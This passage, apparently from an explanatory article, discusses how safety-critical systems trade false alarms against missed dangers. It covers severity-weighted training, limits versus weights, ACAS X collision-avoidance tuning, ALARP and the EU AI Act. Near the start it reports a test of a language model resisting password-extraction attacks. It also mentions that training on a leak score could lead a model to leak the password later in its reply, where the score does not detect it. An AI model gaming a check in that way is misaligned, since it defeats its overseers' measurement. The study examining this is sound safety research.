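In one test, a language model had to keep a password secret. Each test set had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891, of which about three were especially effective attacks. The method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for training simply to reduce leaks. Both lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps. The method improved the forecast by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training for better performance.

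The models were small and the tasks mostly artificial, and the method needs a large training set that already includes the rare hazards. Training on a score can also make the score less informative. For example, a model could learn to leak the password later in its reply, where the score doesn't detect it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained one in none.

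### When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

A system may also have to act before there are enough data to estimate the probability of failure. Löhr and colleagues use a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that is reasonably compatible with the data. Their method compares a new input with training examples using the network's internal representations, and the set is larger when fewer examples are similar. The system then chooses the prediction with the smallest tail loss under the least favourable distribution in the set.

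Suppose a car has crossed a stretch of road $k$ times without crashing. The most likely crash probability is zero, but a crash probability of $q$ would produce the same record with probability $(1-q)^k$. If the set of plausible crash probabilities includes every $q$ for which $(1-q)^k$ is at least 5%, its upper limit is 63% after 3 crossings, 9.5% after 30 and 1% after 300. For large $k$ the limit is again about $3/k$, but here the system uses it to choose its actions.

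Löhr and colleagues tested this on a simulated road grid. A short route through three hazardous cells was better on average than a long detour, but led to a crash in about 27% of drives. An agent that maximised its average reward always took the short route. One that minimised CVaR using the most likely probabilities also took it when the data contained no crash. The agent that used credal sets never crashed, however few observations it had of the hazardous cells.

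In a test on medical images of tissue, the method had a CVaR equal to or lower than that of the other methods, including Ada-CVaR, at all five levels of image corruption. Its average loss was slightly higher when the corruption was mild and lower when it was severe.

The method has no formal guarantee and depends on the network's internal representation. If the network represents a new hazard as similar to many harmless training examples, the credal set will be small and the system will be overconfident. The rarely observed cells in the road test were dangerous, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would avoid a safe road just because it had little data about that road.

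## How much ordinary performance should be given up for fewer serious errors, and who decides?

How many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one accident depends on how people value the two, so no calculation can settle it. Designers can state their answer as a severity weight or as a limit on serious errors. A limit is easier for outsiders to check, but somebody still has to choose it. The most cautious value isn't always the safest, because people ignore or switch off systems that raise too many false alarms.

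### A weight or a limit

Let $F$ be the number of false alarms and $M$ the number of missed dangers. With a weight $\lambda$, training minimises $F + \lambda M$. With a limit $r$, it solves

$$\min F \quad \text{subject to} \quad M \le r$$

Suppose engineers can reduce missed dangers to any number $M$ by lowering an alarm threshold, but the system then raises $900/M$ false alarms. With a limit of 3 missed dangers, the best threshold gives 300 false alarms. Counting each missed danger as 100 false alarms leads to the same threshold, because $900/M + 100M$ is lowest at $M = 3$. The limit therefore implies a weight on missed dangers, called the Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which false alarms increase as the limit gets stricter. A limit of 10 implies a weight of 9, and a limit of 1 implies a weight of 900.

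Designers who start from a limit don't need to know this weight in advance. The training procedure can find it by repeating the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(M - r))$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. A weight of 50 would lead to about 4.2 missed dangers on average, which is above the limit of 3, so the weight rises. A weight of 200 would lead to about 2.1, so it falls.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) compared fixed and adaptive weights on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the adaptive weight, 15 hit the target.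 The adaptive method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that met the requirement most closely. A finer search would probably have found a suitable fixed weight, as they acknowledge, but each attempt requires another training run. The adaptive method slowed a single run by only about 5%.

Ramirez and colleagues' main argument for limits is accountability. A regulator can test the claim that a system misses at most 3 dangers, and everyone can see if the developer relaxes the limit to 5. In the threshold example, lowering the weight from 100 to 36 has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning. They recommend fixed weights for preferences and limits for non-negotiable requirements, and add that meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it in use.

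### When a weight and a limit lead to different models

In the threshold example, every limit has a matching weight, but in other problems a limit may have none. Suppose a team tests three models on the same set of cases, which includes 100 dangerous situations.

| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 100 | 240 | 300 |
| Missed dangers | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Total cost if a missed danger counts 10 | 200 | 300 | 320 |
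| Total cost if a missed danger counts 100 | 1,100 | 840 | 500 |

With a limit of 6 missed dangers, the middle model is the best choice because it meets the limit with fewer false alarms than the strict one. But no weight on missed dangers gives it the lowest weighted error total. The lenient model has the lowest total for weights below 25, and the strict model for weights above 25.

Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with a continuous choice. Their example minimises $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives either 0 or $\pi/2$, whatever the value of $c$. The adaptive method finds the right answer, but only after they dampen its updates to stop it oscillating.

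They treat this as a failure of weights, but the table seems to support that only in part. Moving from the lenient to the middle model adds 35 false alarms for each extra danger caught, while moving from the middle to the strict model adds only 15. A team willing to accept 35 should also be willing to accept 15, so the middle model makes sense only if the limit of 6 has some independent authority, such as a law or a contract.

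Limits can also be impossible to meet together. A limit on missed dangers alone can always be met, because an alarm that sounds constantly misses nothing, but a usable alarm also needs a limit on false alarms. In the threshold example, no setting gives at most 3 missed dangers and at most 200 false alarms. The adaptive weight then keeps growing, which Ramirez and colleagues regard as a useful warning that the requirements conflict. The team can get better sensors or more data, relax a limit openly, or restrict where the system operates. George Pappas, who chaired a US National Academies study of machine learning in safety-critical systems, describes the last option as normal practice among safety engineers in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025).

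### What false alarms do to safety

False alarms also change how people respond to real ones, an effect that the fixed penalty assumed so far leaves out. In a 2013 alert, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated that 85% to 99% of alarms from medical devices require no clinical action. It had received reports of 98 serious events related to alarms over three and a half years, and 80 of the patients had died. In some cases staff had become desensitised, and in others they had turned alarms down or off. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number of events was probably higher.

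The strict model detects 98 of the 100 dangers and the lenient one detects 90. If the strict model's extra false alarms cause operators to ignore more than about 8% of its genuine alarms, it prevents fewer accidents than the lenient one. A training objective that counts only the model's own errors omits this effect on operators.

Designers, too, suppress warnings to avoid false alarms. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the car would respond to an emergency, because it feared false detections would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the delay used up nearly all the remaining time.

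The concern was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and drivers who stop trusting automatic braking may turn it off. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. It knew of no resulting crashes or injuries at the time, and a complaint doesn't prove that the braking was needless.

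### Tuning ACAS X between collisions and alerts

Aviation has some of the most detailed figures on this trade-off. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which can issue instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, called resolution advisories. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations. Pilots approaching closely spaced parallel runways often switch the advisories off because there are so many.

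ACAS X, its successor, minimises a sum of penalties. The penalty is large for a near mid-air collision, defined here as coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and smaller for issuing an alert, strengthening it or reversing its direction. Over fifteen months, Holland and colleagues adjusted these penalties in nine rounds. After each round, they simulated millions of encounters to measure safety and replayed more than 100,000 recorded ones to measure alerts, then changed the penalties connected with whatever had gone wrong.

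| Compared with TCAS | First round | Ninth round |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that reverse direction | Nearly five times as many | 65% to 68% fewer |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climb or descend alerts | More | 28% fewer |

In one encounter in the first round, the system reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which prohibited further reversals instead of only discouraging them. To reduce disruptive alerts, they added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one.

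With the final version of ACAS X, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.48% of what it would be with no system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. Total alerts were also 50% or 59% lower (the paper gives both figures). ACAS X could improve on both measures because TCAS was far from the best achievable combination. Once a system achieves such a combination, cutting alerts further reduces safety somewhat. Holland and colleagues report the collision figure only for the latest version, so their results don't show how much each round of tuning reduced protection, if at all.

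The procedure used costs as weights, but it also required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. The costs were therefore chosen partly to produce acceptable behaviour, and it would be a mistake to read them as estimates of harm.

A European evaluation of a later version found a similar pattern. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories than TCAS and gave a safety benefit of 16% to 24% when pilots followed them. But it issued an advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In the encounters where it issued none, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety overall. It recommended accepting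 the system and telling pilots in training that some very close encounters will produce no advisory.

### The altitude below which the system stays silent

On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. About 20 seconds before the collision, the airliner's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) warned its crew of nearby traffic. It did not issue a resolution advisory, which tells pilots how to manoeuvre, because it suppresses these below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. In a presentation to the NTSB, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) explains that the system worked as designed and that the altitude limits were a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts.

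ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits. When investigators lowered them to 300 feet in simulations of the accident, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. Wagner gives no figure for the additional nuisance alerts that pilots would receive during take-off and landing, when they are busiest, so the simulations are not enough to determine what the limits should be.

The decision involves several institutions. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study whether it can safely lower the altitude limits and, if so, require airlines to install the revised system, but the NTSB can't order the FAA to do either. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the study, which would have to cover the effects on pilots' and controllers' attention and the potential for conflicting alerts, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act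 Section by Section*. The NTSB objected that the bill would not fully implement its recommendations, because a committee would consider the results before any requirement followed. The Air Current reports that the FAA said it may revise the limits but did not commit to requiring ACAS X before the standards had gone through the industry's usual process.

### Where severity figures come from

Many severity figures are expert judgements, such as the air traffic controllers' ratings that Chang and colleagues used. Others come from the cost of accidents. Governments put a value on preventing a death, based largely on how much money people will pay, or give up in wages, for a small reduction in their own risk. The US Department of Transportation set this value at $13.2 million for 2023.

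Suppose a death is valued at $13.2 million and a needless shutdown costs $132,000, so that a death counts 100 times as much as a false alarm. Leaving out injuries and damage, the severity of a missed danger is 100 if every missed danger kills one person, but 10 if only one in ten does. Engineers may have little evidence about how often missed dangers kill, so they could easily set the severity wrong by a factor of ten.

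In the example with three models, this error reverses the choice between the strict model, which is better at a severity of 100, and the lenient one, which is better at 10. Underestimating the severity is the more serious mistake here. If the team uses 10 when the true severity is 100, it picks the lenient model, and the total cost is 1,100 instead of 500. If it uses 100 when the true severity is 10, it picks the strict model, and the total cost is 320 instead of 200.

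However, the break-even severity is 25, so the team doesn't need an exact figure and only has to decide whether more than one in four missed dangers would kill someone.

### Where acceptable levels come from

Structural engineers often work from target failure probabilities. The European standard EN 1990 sets stricter targets for buildings whose failure would have worse consequences. For ordinary buildings, the target reliability index is 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The target rises to 4.3, or about 9 in a million, where the consequences are high, such as in a concert hall, and falls to 3.3, or about 5 in 10,000, where they are low. These probabilities are notional and don't predict how often buildings will actually collapse. Code writers calibrated them largely against designs that had proved acceptable.

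Error-rate targets can be far stricter than testing can demonstrate. Frueh reports Pappas as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, whereas engineers of safety-critical systems want an error rate of one in a billion. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 3 billion independent tests without a failure.

British safety law instead requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive combines this rule with limits on risk. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggested that an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regarded an annual risk below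 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

ALARP resolves the difficulty with the middle model. A limit of 6 missed dangers rules out the lenient model. Compared with the middle model, the strict model raises 15 extra false alarms for each additional danger it catches. Even if a missed danger is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, 15 extra false alarms are hardly out of all proportion to the benefit, so the company should choose the strict model. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad, the case is much stronger. Together, the limit and the bias towards safety lead to the same choice despite the tenfold error. But the rule helps only if the weight given to a false alarm includes its effect on safety. If false alarms cause operators to ignore real alarms, the strict model may not reduce the risk at all.

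### Can a number hide how little anyone knows?

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), of Norway's offshore safety regulator, criticise a narrow concept of risk that concentrates on probabilities and consequences. This concept works best for stable, familiar processes where incident reports provide good evidence. Since 2015, Norwegian petroleum regulations have instead defined risk as the consequences of an activity together with the associated uncertainty. On this view, assessors should also report how strong the knowledge behind their assessment is.

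They argue that this knowledge is especially weak for AI. The regulator has received no reports of AI incidents in the industry, but there are no criteria for reporting them and nobody has investigated one, so the absence of reports is very weak evidence of safety. In audits and meetings, they found developers who did not know the industry's major hazards, and project teams that had not adequately considered what a wrong prediction could cause. Many managers assumed that a human would notice a failure and intervene, often without knowing the research on how badly people monitor automated systems.

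Lootz and colleagues don't discuss training objectives, but their criticism applies to such objectives. A severity weight of 100 has the same effect on training whether it comes from a thousand accident investigations or from a guess, and the trained model contains no record of which it was.

A defender of numerical measures can reply that a team gives weights to errors even if it never states them. A team that refuses to quantify severity and minimises the number of errors gives a missed danger the same weight as a false alarm. A team that picks a limit of 3 missed dangers in the threshold example implies a weight of 100, even if nobody calculates it. Writing the weight down at least allows operators, regulators and the people at risk to object to it.

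The reply is right that a choice is unavoidable, but it doesn't answer the complaint about weak knowledge. Developers can partly address that complaint by recording the evidence for each figure, giving a plausible range, and checking whether the choice of model changes within that range. If the severity could be anything from 10 to 100, either the lenient or the strict model could be better, and it is worth learning more about the consequences. The strict model is better throughout a range of 50 to 5,000.

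Norwegian regulation calls for caution when knowledge is weak and the possible consequences are great. This principle gives clear advice about whether to deploy an unproven system. It is less helpful for setting an alarm threshold, because whether a higher or lower threshold is more cautious depends on how operators react to false alarms.

### What rules and standards require

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. Providers must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. These thresholds are closer to a limit on risk than to a weight on it. Providers choose them, subject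 to standards and oversight. Lootz and colleagues expect AI in the offshore and energy industries to count as high-risk.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Technical guidance covers the development process in more detail:

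| Document | Field | Relevance to the training objective |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Road vehicles | Developers derive safety requirements for the AI from hazards to the vehicle and argue that it meets them |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Functional safety in general | Describes risks and methods; as a technical report, it sets no requirements |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 (2024) | Aviation | Applicants should document the choice of loss function and its link to the performance metrics |
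| DNV-RP-0671 (2023) | AI-enabled systems in industry | Describes how to build justified trust in a system through assurance |

Neither these documents nor Article 9 appears to require the training objective to reflect the severity of errors. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, comes closest, because an applicant whose performance metrics include severity would have to explain how the training loss relates to those metrics. The applicant could still train on average error and account for severity elsewhere.

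DNV's recent work has moved in the same direction as the rules. *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* combines assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with risk models that include uncertainty. In another paper from 2026, on energy networks, DNV calls for governance, assurance and monitoring, according to OE Digital. Neither paper's published description repeats the 2018 recommendation to put a risk measure in the objective function.

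Rules have good reason to focus on results, because developers may control severe errors with a decision threshold, an independent barrier or better data, and a rule that prescribed the loss function would favour one method without guaranteeing that it worked. But a rule about results requires somebody to set the acceptable level. Jonathan How, a member of the National Academies committee, told a webinar on its report that guidance for machine learning in safety-critical settings has progressed a lot but remains inadequate for future needs, according to Frueh. Until regulators or industry standards set these levels, developers will often choose the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers themselves, and Article 9 does not require them to publish the weights they gave to each.
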